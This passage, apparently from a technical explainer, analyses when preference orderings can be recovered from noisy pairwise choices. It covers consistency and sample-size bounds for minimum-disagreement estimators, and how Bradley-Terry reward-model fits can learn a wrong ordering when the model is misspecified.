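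But the estimator picks the preference in P with the highest observed agreement, which favors preferences whose agreement is high by chance. If P is infinite, then at every sample size some preference may have observed agreement far above its expected agreement, even though the two converge for each individual preference. The proof therefore needs uniform convergence, which means that the largest gap between observed and expected agreement, over all preferences in P, shrinks to zero.

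Shi sets out the standard argument, which reduces the infinite class to a finite number of averages. In the disc, it goes as follows:

1. Divide the directions into 360 arcs, each 1° wide.
2. For each arc, keep track of the observed agreement of its middle direction. Also keep track of the share of sampled pairs that at least one direction in the arc ranks differently from the middle one. The expected value of this share is 1/180, or about 0.56%.
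3. These are 720 averages. Because there are finitely many, a large enough sample will very probably bring all of them as close as we like to their expected values at the same time.
4. Any other direction lies in one of the arcs. Its observed agreement differs from that of the middle direction by at most about 0.56 percentage points, and its expected agreement by at most 0.17 points. So its own gap is at most about 0.7 points, plus whatever small error remains in the averages.

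Narrower arcs make the bound as small as we like. The same argument works for other classes if finitely many small neighbourhoods cover P and preferences in the same neighbourhood rank nearly all pairs the same way.

P is compact because it is closed, and this gives the finite cover. The other requirement follows from continuity. If ≽ ranks x strictly above y, so does every preference close enough to ≽. This argument can fail only when ≽ ranks x and y equally, which happens with probability zero. Expected agreement is therefore also continuous in the preference.

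Chambers and colleagues cite a lemma from Newey and McFadden to get uniform convergence, but Shi points out that the lemma lacks a technical condition its proof relies on. The largest gap within each small neighbourhood must be measurable (have a well-defined probability distribution). Shi adds that this condition holds for the maximum score estimator, where agreement is a semicontinuous function of the data and the weights. Continuity of preferences gives the same property in Theorem 2, so the result still holds.

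The last step puts the pieces together. Suppose that every preference's observed agreement is within ε of its expected agreement. Then the expected agreement of the estimate ≽ₙ is at least its observed agreement minus ε. Its observed agreement is at least that of ≽*, because ≽ₙ has the highest in the class. And the observed agreement of ≽* is at least its expected agreement minus ε. Therefore

A(≽ₙ) ≥ A(≽*) − 2ε.

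So the estimate's expected agreement is nearly as high as that of the true preference, ≽*. In the disc, expected agreement falls by one percentage point for every 3° away from the true direction. If no gap exceeds one point, the estimate's expected agreement is at most two points below the maximum, so the estimate is within 6° of the true direction. In general, the preferences in P that lie at least η from ≽* form a compact set. Expected agreement is continuous and is below A(≽*) everywhere in this set, so its maximum there is also below A(≽*). Once 2ε is smaller than the difference between A(≽*) and that maximum, the estimate must be within η of ≽*.

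The estimate doesn't have to minimise disagreements exactly. Newey and McFadden show that the argument still works if the estimate falls short of the best score by an amount that shrinks to zero. They also warn that the argument applies only to the global optimum, so a search that gets stuck at a local optimum has no guarantee of converging.

### Why a rich class does not cause overfitting

Overfitting means treating noise in the data as part of the person's preference. Chambers and colleagues identify it as a challenge for Theorem 2 because, for many common sets of options, some locally strict preference fits any finite set of choices perfectly, including the mistakes. If P contained all such preferences, the estimator would always find one with an observed agreement of 100%. But if the person errs on 20% of pairs, the true preference has an expected agreement of 80%, and no other preference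 can have a higher one. The largest gap between observed and expected agreement would therefore be at least 20 percentage points, however much data the analyst collected.

Closed classes can be very flexible too. Suppose people always prefer more thoroughness and more caution, and P is the closed class of monotone preferences from the previous section. If the analyst happened to draw only options on a downward-sloping line, no option would have more of both features than another, and any pattern of answers, however random, would fit some preference in P. Theorem 2 still holds for this class.

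A monotone preference that fits a mistaken choice will disagree with many correct ones as the sample grows. Suppose the person truly prefers x to y but picks y by accident. A monotone preference that fits this choice must also rank every option with more of both features than y above every option with less of both than x. For options close enough to x and y, this is the reverse of the person's true preference, so the person will usually choose against it. A larger sample contains more of these nearby pairs, but fitting the original mistake still removes only one disagreement. The estimator therefore eventually does better by leaving the mistake unexplained. The zigzag preferences avoid these extra disagreements because they can put a narrow peak at y without changing how they rank most of the options around it.

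Adding the missing limits to the class of all locally strict preferences would make it compact, but it would not guarantee convergence to the true preference. One of those limits is total indifference, which agrees with every choice and would therefore score higher than the true preference. Expected agreement would also no longer be continuous, because the zigzag preferences converge to total indifference, whose expected agreement is 100%, while their own expected agreement never exceeds that of the true preference. The class therefore has to be closed and contain only locally strict preferences.

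Newey and McFadden remark that compactness is often implausible or hard to check when the unknown is a function rather than a short list of numbers. In Theorem 2, compactness follows from closedness, but the analyst still has to show that the class is closed.

They also have to be right that the true preference is in the class. With error-free choices, a wrong class would eventually fail to fit. When choices contain errors, even the right class will disagree with some of them, so the disagreement count alone can't show whether the class is wrong. If the best direction in the disc contradicts 35% of choices, the person may err on 35% of pairs, or they may rarely err but have a preference that no direction describes well.

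### What convergence in probability promises

Theorem 2 establishes that the estimator is consistent. For every tolerance η > 0,

Pr( ρ(≽ₙ, ≽*) < η ) → 1 as n → ∞,

where ρ is a distance between preferences, such as the angle between two directions in the disc.

The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be for a given tolerance, and deriving a convergence rate requires further assumptions. The required n depends on the preference class, the sampling distribution and the error rates, and the analyst may not know the last two. If the person in the disc erred on 45% of pairs instead of 20%, the peak of expected agreement would stay in the same place, but its sides would be only a sixth as steep, so a direction far from the truth could more easily agree best with the sample by chance.

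The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about the analyst's particular sample. In about one in 30 sets of ten comparisons, the person in the disc errs at least five times, and the direction opposite to the truth then fits the data at least as well as the truth does. With 100 comparisons, the chance is below one in a billion. It never reaches zero, though, and the analyst can't tell from the estimate alone whether the sample is an unlucky one. They need a separate method to judge how far off the estimate might be. Rosen and Ura provide one for Manski's model, valid for finite samples, in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*.

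Convergence in probability also concerns each sample size separately. As a single experiment grows, its estimate can still leave the tolerance again and again, as long as the probability of being outside it at sample size n approaches zero as n grows. Newey and McFadden note that if the uniform convergence in the previous steps holds with probability 1, the same proof shows that, with probability 1, the estimate eventually stays within the tolerance.

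An estimate within the tolerance can still rank some pairs wrongly. In the disc, a one-degree error misranks only pairs of options whose true scores differ by less than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

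## How many comparisons and how much computation does recovery take?

Theorem 2 does not give the required sample size. Theorem 3 gives an upper bound on it for the minimum-disagreement estimator, provided the preference class is not too flexible. Chambers and colleagues call the required size N(η, δ) and define it as the smallest sample size at and above which the estimate is within η of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever preference in P is the true one. A sample as large as the bound is sufficient, but a much smaller one may be too.

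### What the sample size depends on

The first ingredient is the separation r(η), the least expected agreement that a preference can lose by being at least η away from the truth:

r(η) = inf { A(≽*) − A(≽) : ≽ and ≽* in P, ρ(≽, ≽*) ≥ η }.

Here A is the expected agreement when ≽* is the true preference. In the disc, a direction 30° from the true one has an expected agreement that is lower by 0.6 × 30/180, so r(30°) = 0.1.

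The other ingredient is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. In a 2020 talk, Chambers and colleagues explained it as a game. Alicia proposes k questions, Roberto answers them however he likes, and Alicia wins if some preference in the class fits all his answers. The VC dimension is the largest k for which she can always win.

The VC dimension of the directions in the disc is 2. Two questions can divide the circle into four arcs, one for each possible pattern of answers. Three questions divide it into at most six arcs, but there are eight patterns, so Roberto can always find a pattern that no direction fits. The first three choices in the previous section's table form such a pattern.

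Theorem 3 keeps the assumptions of Theorem 2 and adds that the VC dimension, V, is finite. Then

N(η, δ) = O( ln(1/δ) / r(η)² ).

The proof puts numbers on the uniform convergence argument of the previous section:

1. Replacing one comparison changes the observed agreement of any preference by at most 1/n. It therefore changes the largest gap between observed and expected agreement by at most 1/n too. A standard inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2t²n), the largest gap in either direction is at most t above its average.
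2. A theorem about classes with finite VC dimension shows that this average is at most 72√(V log(4e²)/n), except in small samples.
3. As before, the estimate must be within η of the truth once twice the largest gap is less than r(η).

Solving for n gives a sufficient sample size of

(144√(V log(4e²)) + √(2 ln(2/δ)))² / r(η)².

Unlike the estimate itself, this sample size depends on how often the person errs, through r(η). If the error rate in the disc were 45%, r(30°) would be a sixth as large and the formula would give a sample size 36 times as large.

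### Fourteen million comparisons or a hundred

Suppose the analyst wants to be within 30° of the true direction with 95% confidence. With V = 2, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives (374.7 + 2.7)² / 0.01, or about 14 million comparisons. A person who answered one every ten seconds without a break would need four and a half years. Almost all of the comparisons come from the term containing V, so raising the confidence to 99.9% adds less than 1% to the total.

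Rejecting a single rival takes far less data. For example, a rival direction of 67° disagrees with the true direction, about 37°, on a sixth of all pairs, so about 17 of 100 comparisons help distinguish them. The rival fits the choices at least as well as the true direction only if the person errs on at least half of those comparisons, which has about a 0.7% chance of happening.

In the disc, having to reject the infinitely many directions more than 30° off accounts for little of the gap between 100 and 14 million. As w turns steadily away from the true direction, the number of choices it contradicts changes by one each time w changes its ranking of an observed pair. The count rises if the person answered that question correctly, which has probability 80%, and falls if they erred. For the estimator to choose a direction more than 30° off, the count must be back at or below its starting level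 after roughly 17 such changes. This is unlikely, because if the count is s above its starting level, the chance that it ever returns is at most (1/4)^s. Adding the chances for both ways of turning gives a probability below 2% that 100 comparisons produce an estimate 30° or more from the truth.

Most of the gap therefore comes from the generality of the bound. The formula has to hold for any class with a VC dimension of 2, any sampling distribution and any pattern of errors with the same separation, and its large constant comes from an inequality that covers all these cases. The proof also allows separately for bad luck in how often the true direction and its rival agree with the observed choices. But two directions 30° apart rank five sixths of the pairs the same way, and luck on those pairs affects both equally.

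The bound also grows too fast as the tolerance shrinks. Reducing the tolerance from 30° to 1° makes r a thirtieth as large, so the formula gives 900 times as many comparisons, or about 13 billion. The step-counting argument gives only 30 times as many, or about 3,000.

### When people err more on close calls

The figure of 3,000 depends on the error rate being the same for every comparison. A person who errs more often on close calls is harder to learn from, because only close calls can distinguish the true direction from directions very near it.

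A rough calculation shows how much harder recovery becomes when close choices are noisier. Two directions a small angle φ apart disagree on a share of pairs proportional to φ, so with n comparisons, the noise in the difference between their observed agreement rates is proportional to √(φ/n). The directions can be distinguished once the expected difference exceeds this noise. With a flat error rate, the expected difference is proportional to φ, so the estimation error shrinks like 1/n. If choice probabilities instead approach one half linearly as the score difference shrinks, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the expected difference is proportional only to φ². Setting φ² equal to √(φ/n) gives an error that shrinks like n^(−1/3).

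This cube-root rate is a well-known drawback of Manski's maximum score estimator. Yan and Yoo (2019), in *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data*, extend the estimator to people who rank several options at once and find the same rate. At this rate, halving the error takes eight times as many observations. It takes four times as many for most estimators that assume the correct formula for the choice probabilities. Theorem 3 is again pessimistic, since halving the error raises its bound sixteenfold when r is proportional to φ².

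Yan and Yoo also construct a smoothed version of their estimator, in which the score changes gradually, instead of in jumps, as the weights change. With n observations, its error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), so halving the error takes fewer than six times as many observations. The smoothed estimator is also asymptotically normal, so the usual confidence intervals apply, whereas the original has a non-standard distribution. The smoothed version requires the additional assumption that the underlying probabilities vary smoothly.

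### More prizes, more comparisons?

For expected utility, Chambers and colleagues turn Theorem 3 into an explicit rate. A preference over lotteries with d prizes is a list v of d utilities, scaled as before, and the distance between two preferences is the ordinary distance between their lists. The lotteries are drawn uniformly. The error rates must satisfy, for some constants C > 0 and k,

q(p, p′) ≥ ½ + C |v·p − v·p′|^k

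whenever lottery p is strictly better than p′. A person with a flat error rate meets this condition with k = 0, and one whose choice probabilities approach one half in proportion to the utility difference meets it with k = 1. Corollary 4 of the November 2020 version then states that

N(η, δ) = O( ln(1/δ) / η^(8(d−1)+4k) ).

The exponent rises by 8 with each extra prize. When k = 0, halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) with three prizes and by about 4 billion with five. The supplement to the published paper contains a corresponding result for people who also have their own beliefs about s possible states of the world. The exponent in that result is 8s(d−1) + 4k, which equals the original exponent when s = 1. The 2020 text says the corollary implies an error of order (1/n)^(1/d), but this doesn't follow from the formula. Solving the formula for η gives an error of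 order (1/n)^(1/(8(d−1)+4k)), which shrinks much more slowly as n grows.

These exponents are large mostly because of the method of proof. Lotteries over three prizes, for example, form a triangle, and a preference over them is an angle, just as in the disc. With a flat error rate, r is then roughly proportional to η, so the bound in Theorem 3 only quadruples when the tolerance halves. The proof of the corollary gives a far smaller r because it counts very few of the pairs on which two preferences disagree. It places a ball of radius η²/(10d) around each of two particular lotteries and counts only pairs with one lottery in each ball. As η shrinks, the share of such pairs falls like η^(4(d−1)).

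The bound on the number of comparisons can be improved for any number of prizes. Two preferences at an angle φ disagree about p and p′ whenever the difference p − p′ falls in a wedge of angle φ, which happens with probability at least proportional to φ. Under the condition on errors above, r(η) is therefore at least proportional to η^(k+1). By Theorem 3, a sample of order ln(1/δ) / η^(2(k+1)) is then enough, and the exponent no longer depends on d. Extra prizes still raise the constant factor, partly because the VC dimension grows with the number of prizes.

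For bundles of d goods, Chambers and colleagues derive an exponent of 4d + 2k, where k now describes how error rates depend on the distance between two bundles. This result covers classes with a fixed formula, such as utility functions with a constant elasticity of substitution (a standard model of how readily people trade one good for another). It doesn't cover the class of all monotone preferences, which has an infinite VC dimension. As the previous section noted, some monotone preference fits any pattern of answers about options on a downward-sloping line, so Alicia can win the game at any size. The estimator is still consistent for that class, but Theorem 3 gives no sample size for it.

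### Ranking a finite list

Many practical problems involve a fixed list of items, such as ten candidate replies to one prompt. The theorems so far exclude this case because a preference over a finite list cannot be locally strict. However, a parallel theory covers data consisting of whole rankings. Its target is the Kemeny median, the ranking that disagrees with a randomly drawn ranking on the fewest pairs on average.

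*Ranking Median Regression* (Clémençon, Korba and Sibony, 2017) restates the main results, which Korba and colleagues proved earlier that year. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that item i ranks above item j. The key condition is stochastic transitivity, which means that if pᵢⱼ ≥ ½ and pⱼₖ ≥ ½, then pᵢₖ ≥ ½. The strict form also requires that no pᵢⱼ equals ½. A person with a strict, transitive preference who satisfies the better-than-chance condition meets the strict form, because pᵢⱼ > ½ exactly when i is better than j.

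Under strict stochastic transitivity, the Kemeny median is unique, and each item's rank in it is one plus the number of items that beat it more than half the time. Social choice theorists call this the Copeland ranking. If a person has a true ranking and errs less than half the time on every pair, the Kemeny median is that true ranking.

The estimate improves more slowly when some of the pᵢⱼ are close to one half. If they can be arbitrarily close, the expected number of excess disagreements shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of rankings, and no method can do better in the worst case. Deciding which of two items is better with 95% confidence takes seven independent answers if the person picks the better one 80% of the time, but about 6,800 if they pick it 51% of the time. But getting a 51% pair wrong adds few disagreements.

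If every pᵢⱼ is at least h away from one half, the excess shrinks exponentially. Clémençon and colleagues give the bound

(n²(n−1)²/8) · (1 − 4h²)^(N/2)

for a list of n items. With ten items and h = 0.3, which corresponds to an error rate of at most 20%, this is about 1,000 × 0.8^N. After 50 rankings it is about 0.014 disagreements. A list of 20 items needs only about 13 more rankings for the same bound, although each ranking is also more work, since it settles 190 pairs instead of 45.

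Finite lists allow exponential rates because there are only finitely many pairs to get right, each with a fixed margin. In the disc, there are always wrong directions so close to the true one that the data have not yet ruled them out.

### Finding the ranking with the fewest disagreements

In the disc, computation is easy. The directions that fit a given choice form a half circle with two endpoints, so n choices divide the circle into at most 2n arcs. A computer can sort the endpoints, go around the circle once and update the number of contradicted choices at each endpoint.

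With more features, the arcs become regions on a higher-dimensional sphere, and their number can grow very quickly. For example, 100 choices can create nearly 4 trillion regions when there are ten features. Chambers and colleagues acknowledged in their talk that computing the estimator "may be computationally challenging", depending on the class.

For finite lists, we can represent each observed choice as an arrow from the chosen item to the rejected one. If someone chose a over b, b over c and c over a, the arrows form a cycle, and any ranking must contradict at least one of them. In general, removing the arrows that a ranking contradicts leaves no cycles. Conversely, if removing some arrows leaves no cycles, we can rank the items so that all the remaining arrows point downwards. Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices is therefore the same problem as removing the fewest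 arrows to eliminate all cycles, which computer scientists call the minimum feedback arc set problem. It is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for every instance would also provide fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and finding the best ranking is often much easier with good data. If the majorities in the sample are transitive, the Copeland ranking contradicts only the minority on every pair, so no ranking can do better. Clémençon and Irurozki (2026), in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*, note that most popular ranking models, including Bradley-Terry, satisfy stochastic transitivity. Under such a model, if every pair has a clear margin, a large enough sample will very probably have transitive majorities, and the analyst can find the best ranking by counting each item's pairwise majority wins.

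If the sample majorities contain a cycle, Clémençon and colleagues suggest ordering the items by their average rank, the Borda count. The exponential bound above holds whatever ranking the analyst uses in this case, because the probability of a cycle falls exponentially as the data grow.

Approximation algorithms usually guarantee a solution within some factor of the optimum, but the consistency theorem doesn't cover that guarantee. It requires the gap between the estimate's score and the best score to shrink to zero as the sample grows. In the disc example, the true direction contradicts 20% of choices however large the sample is, so an algorithm that guarantees at most twice the minimum could return a direction that contradicts 40%, which is 60° from the truth. Even a guarantee of within 1% of the minimum would allow an error of about 0.6° that more data wouldn't remove.

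Another approach is to minimise something easier than the number of disagreements. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, use least squares to give each item a score, so that differences in score match the observed pairwise margins as closely as possible. This requires only linear algebra and extends the Borda count to data with missing comparisons. The part of the margins that no scores can explain shows how cyclic the data are. If the cycles are mostly local, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may be unreliable while the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th is reliable.

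Theorem 2 does not cover the least-squares ranking either, which minimises a different quantity. Clémençon and colleagues give a guarantee for the special case in which margins add up along a chain. For example, if a beats b 55% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, a must beat c 65% of the time. A least-squares fit that imposes this condition gives a ranking whose disagreements with the sample exceed the minimum by an amount of order 1/√N. This excess shrinks to zero as N grows, so the consistency argument still works. The logistic loss used to train reward models is another tractable replacement, and it requires separate justification.

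## Does the choice of estimator change the ordering that is learned?

It can. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, fitting it gives the right ordering and needs less data than minimising disagreements. But even if a person's choices satisfy the better-than-chance condition on every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit can give the wrong ordering, however many questions they answer. Minimising disagreements eventually recovers the right ordering from the same choices.

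### When the Bradley-Terry model is true

A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model satisfies the better-than-chance condition, so minimum disagreement recovers their ordering. Maximum likelihood recovers it too, along with the sizes of the gaps.

Maximum likelihood also uses information that minimum disagreement doesn't use. Suppose a person compares replies a and b with a third reply h, but never with each other. They pick a over h 90% of the time and b over h 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a's reward is about 2.2 above h's and b's is about 0.4 above it, so a ranks above b. Minimum disagreement can't order a and b, because a ≻ b ≻ h and b ≻ a ≻ h contradict the same choices.

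Such indirect inferences work best when many short chains of comparisons link two items. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error in an estimated gap partly by the "effective resistance" between the two items, which is the electrical resistance there would be between them if every comparison were a wire. When the analyst picks pairs at random, the result requires only slightly more comparisons than it takes to link all the items. With 1,000 items, linking them this way takes about 0.7% of all pairs.

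When the model is true, no other estimator can do much better than maximum likelihood. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, study the case where each pair of n items is compared once. Maximum likelihood then estimates the choice probabilities with a mean squared error that shrinks like 1/n, and they prove that no other estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

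In reward modelling, each reply usually appears in only one comparison. Developers therefore can't estimate a separate reward for every reply, so they rely on a network that computes rewards from features. Sun and colleagues prove that such a network's estimates of reward gaps converge to the true gaps over most of the feature space. They assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is a smooth enough function of the features, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

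### Why the Bradley-Terry ordering is the Borda ordering

To see what happens when the model is false, we need the equations that the fitted rewards solve. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of times the person compares items i and j, and pᵢⱼ the share of those comparisons in which they pick i. With σ for the logistic function, the logarithm of the likelihood is

ℓ(r) = Σ nᵢⱼ [ pᵢⱼ log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) + pⱼᵢ log σ(rⱼ − rᵢ) ],

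where the sum runs over all pairs. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each reward rᵢ is zero, which gives

Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The left-hand side is the number of comparisons item i won, and the right-hand side is its expected number of wins under the fitted model. So the fit reproduces every item's total wins, but not necessarily the results for each pair.

Now suppose every pair has the same number of comparisons. We can divide both sides by that number and then add ½, which equals σ(rᵢ − rᵢ):

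½ + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ = G(rᵢ), where G(t) = Σₖ σ(t − rₖ).

The sum over j leaves out i, but the sum over k includes every item, so G is the same increasing function for all items. An item therefore has a higher fitted reward exactly when its sum of pᵢⱼ is larger. That sum is its Borda score times the number of other items, so with equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry ordering is the same as the Borda ordering.

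The Borda ordering is correct under strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if i is better than j, the person picks i over any third item at least as often as they pick j over it. Each term in i's sum is then at least as large as the matching term in j's. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, note that this condition covers the Bradley-Terry model and many patterns that the model can't represent.

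One of those patterns is a flat error rate. If a person ranks a list of items and errs on 20% of comparisons for every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit gets their ordering right but their choice probabilities wrong. Shah and colleagues simulated a flat error rate of 10% and fitted the Thurstone model, which uses a normal curve where Bradley-Terry uses a logistic one. The error in the estimated probabilities did not shrink as they added items.

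Real choices seem to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity more often than any specific formula. Shah and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which Ballinger and Wilcox rejected all the formulas they tried, whereas the condition "usually survives scrutiny".

### Three replies and a wrong ordering

The ordering can change, as in this example. A person compares three chatbot replies. Reply b is cautious, reply c is a copy of b with a mistake in it, and reply a is more thorough than either but less cautious. The person's true ordering is a ≻ b ≻ c. The mistake is obvious when b and c are side by side, so the person picks b over c 95% of the time. Comparing a with either of the others means weighing thoroughness against caution, which the person finds hard, so they pick a only 55% of the time.

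With equal numbers of comparisons, the Borda sums are

- a: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10
- b: 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40
- c: 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50

so the Bradley-Terry fit puts b first. If we set c's reward to 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.89 for a and 1.33 for b.

| Choice | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 55% | 39% |
| a over c | 55% | 71% |
| b over c | 95% | 79% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, b's large lead over c and a's small lead over c imply that b is better than a. This indirect evidence outweighs the direct comparisons between a and b. More data doesn't correct the error, because the error comes from the choice probabilities themselves. After 100 comparisons of each pair, the fit already puts b first more than 99% of the time.

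The true ordering, a ≻ b ≻ c, contradicts 45% of the a–b choices, 45% of the a–c choices and 5% of the b–c choices, or 31.7% overall. The ordering b ≻ a ≻ c contradicts 35%, and the other four contradict more. Minimum disagreement therefore converges to the true ordering, but slowly, because the majority has a 95% chance of favouring a over b only after about 270 comparisons of the two.

The choice of estimator can also change the learned ordering when rewards depend on features. In the earlier disc example, the person whose direction is 37° errs on 40% of the pairs that differ more in caution than in thoroughness, but on only 10% of the rest. Minimum disagreement converges to 37°. For a Bradley-Terry fit with reward w·x, the likelihood equations involve the average of x − y, weighted by the probability of choosing x. Because the sampling distribution is symmetric, these equations imply that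 the fitted direction is the average direction from the rejected option to the chosen one.

This person's answers about caution are so noisy that they largely cancel out in the average. The fitted direction is therefore about 12°, as if the person cared much less about caution than they do, and it misranks 14% of all pairs. With a flat error rate, the average direction is w, so both estimators would recover it.

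### What the fit converges to when the model is false

Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model can represent a set of choice probabilities if and only if each reply y can be assigned a positive number h(y) such that the odds of picking y over y′ always equal h(y)/h(y′). The rewards are then the logarithms of these numbers. For three replies, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. In the example, the first two odds are about 1.22 and 19, so the person would have to pick a over c about 96% of the time.

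Pukdee and colleagues also relate the condition to how a data set might arise. If someone draws the preferred reply from one distribution and the rejected reply from another, independently for each prompt, the choice probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form. Conversely, any choice probabilities of that form could have come from such a process. They warn that the condition may fail badly when people create the preferred reply by editing the rejected one. Replies b and c in the example are related in this way.

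If the condition fails, the fit converges to the rewards that minimise

Σ (share of comparisons spent on the pair) × KL(true choice probability ‖ fitted choice probability),

where the sum again runs over all pairs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and it is zero only if they match. In the example, the three divergences add up to about 0.21 for the best fit. Any rewards that put a level with b or above it give at least 0.24.

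Because this sum weights each pair by how often the person compares it, the sampling distribution can change the fitted ordering. Suppose there are w comparisons of b and c for every comparison of a and b, and for every comparison of a and c. At the tipping point, a and b have the same fitted reward, so the fitted probability of a over b is 0.5. Let s be the fitted probability that either of them beats c. The likelihood equations for a and b are

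0.5 + s = 0.55 + 0.55,

0.5 + ws = 0.45 + 0.95w.

The first gives s = 0.6, and the second then gives w = 1/7. If b–c comparisons are less than a seventh as common as comparisons of each other pair, the fit returns a ≻ b ≻ c, the right ordering. The Borda scores haven't changed, and b's is still the highest, so Bradley-Terry and Borda can give different orderings when some pairs are compared more often than others.

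Making b–c comparisons rare works here only because we know which pair causes the problem. An analyst who doesn't know might just as easily make the ordering worse. Minimum disagreement converges to the same ordering for any w above zero.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this account of the fit on synthetic data. They started with choice probabilities that follow the Bradley-Terry model, then altered them to violate the model without changing the closest Bradley-Terry rewards. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to these rewards for both the original and the altered data. The average error in the choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data.

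#### Margin and connectivity

When the model is true, two properties determine how quickly the fit learns the ordering. One is the margin, the gap between the true rewards of two replies. A fit ranks a pair correctly if its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues spaced the rewards evenly without changing their order, which widened the smallest gaps. The fit then ranked more pairs correctly, especially with little data.

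The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons determine the gaps that matter in later use. It is low if two reward functions in the model's class can nearly agree on the gaps in the training comparisons but differ widely on the replies in the test set. The bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

To see whether this matters in practice, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets. They tested all the models on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, labeled by another reward model.

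| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beats the first two despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory, but four data sets are weak evidence. UltraFeedback benefits from matching the test data, and PKU-SafeRLHF scores slightly higher than HH-RLHF even though it is lower on both measures.

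Neither property protects against misspecification. In the three-reply example, the comparison that distorts the fit, b against c, also has by far the clearest result.

### Aiming at the ordering directly

Since the Bradley-Terry loss is designed to match choice probabilities, a natural remedy is to optimise the ordering directly, as Sun and colleagues do with order consistency. Their objective is the share of human labels that agree with a reward model's ordering, so maximising it is the same as minimising disagreements.

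Sun and colleagues assume that the probability of a correct label increases with the gap between the two true rewards. The three-reply example violates this assumption, because the gap between a and c is larger than the gap between b and c, but the person labels the first pair correctly only 55% of the time and the second 95% of the time. The assumption implies strong stochastic transitivity, so where it holds, a Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons would also find the right ordering.

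Their guarantee uses two numbers, ε below 0.15 and δ below 1. Suppose that

1. the learned ordering agrees with at least a share 1 − δε of the labels, and
2. on all but a share κ of pairs, labels are correct with probability at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε.

Then the learned ordering agrees with the true one on at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs.

The first condition requires more than 85% agreement with the labels. If a person errs on 20% of pairs, even their true ordering agrees with only 80% of their choices on average, so with enough data no ordering will qualify. The guarantee is also loose. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and κ = 0, it requires 99.5% agreement with labels that are at least 97.3% accurate, but gives only 70% agreement with the truth. A simpler argument gives at least 96.8%, because the learned ordering can be wrong about a pair only if it disagrees with the label or the label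 is wrong, and at most 3.2% of pairs meet either condition.

In practice, developers can't easily maximise agreement, because it changes in jumps as the rewards change. Sun and colleagues therefore substitute either the Bradley-Terry loss or a classifier that looks at each reply separately and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. In the three-reply example with equal numbers of comparisons, the classifier would learn win rates of 55% for a, 70% for b and 25% for c, so it would put b first too. If b–c comparisons were a fifth as common as each of the others, b's win rate would fall to 53% and the classifier would put a first. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same data would still put b first.

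Changing the loss function doesn't solve the general problem. Most practical training methods use convex losses, whose bowl shape lets a computer find the minimum by moving downhill. The Bradley-Terry loss, for example, is convex in the rewards. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) shows that many common convex losses for pairwise data don't minimise disagreements, even with unlimited data. They can fail even when there is little noise, and the failures include losses that work well for sorting items into two categories. This is less surprising given that minimising disagreements is computationally hard in the worst case.

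Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, prove a broader result for a different target ordering. They take the share of each rival's defeats that came against a given item, and add up these shares to get the item's score. In the example, the scores are 1.28 for a, 1.13 for b and 0.58 for c, which put the items in their true order. But with three or more items, no convex loss on single comparisons always recovers the ordering by these scores.

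Their remedy is to combine repeated answers before fitting. Suppose the analyst asks each of the three questions 19 times, keeps only the majority answer, and repeats this many times. The majority answer favours a over b about 67% of the time, a over c equally often, and b over c almost always. The Borda sums become 1.34 for a and 1.33 for b, so a Bradley-Terry fit to the majority answers ranks a first. With 17 answers per question, it would still rank b first.

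This takes a lot of answers, and it works only if the person's errors are independent each time they see the same question. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, the other 18 add nothing. Taking majorities also discards information that maximum likelihood could use if the Bradley-Terry model were true.

### Where minimum disagreement does worse

Minimum disagreement also has a serious weakness when data is limited. Swapping two neighbouring items in a ranking changes only whether the ranking agrees with the direct comparisons between them. So the ranking with the fewest disagreements must order every pair of neighbours by the majority of their direct comparisons, regardless of how each did against the other items. Shah and colleagues describe this as making "only local decisions".

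They illustrate this with three equally large groups of items and one comparison per pair. Items in the first two groups beat each other half the time. Against the third group, items in the first group always win, while those in the second win 75% of the time. The first group is clearly stronger, but a ranking that places the whole second group above the first is as likely as the correct ranking to disagree with few of the comparisons.

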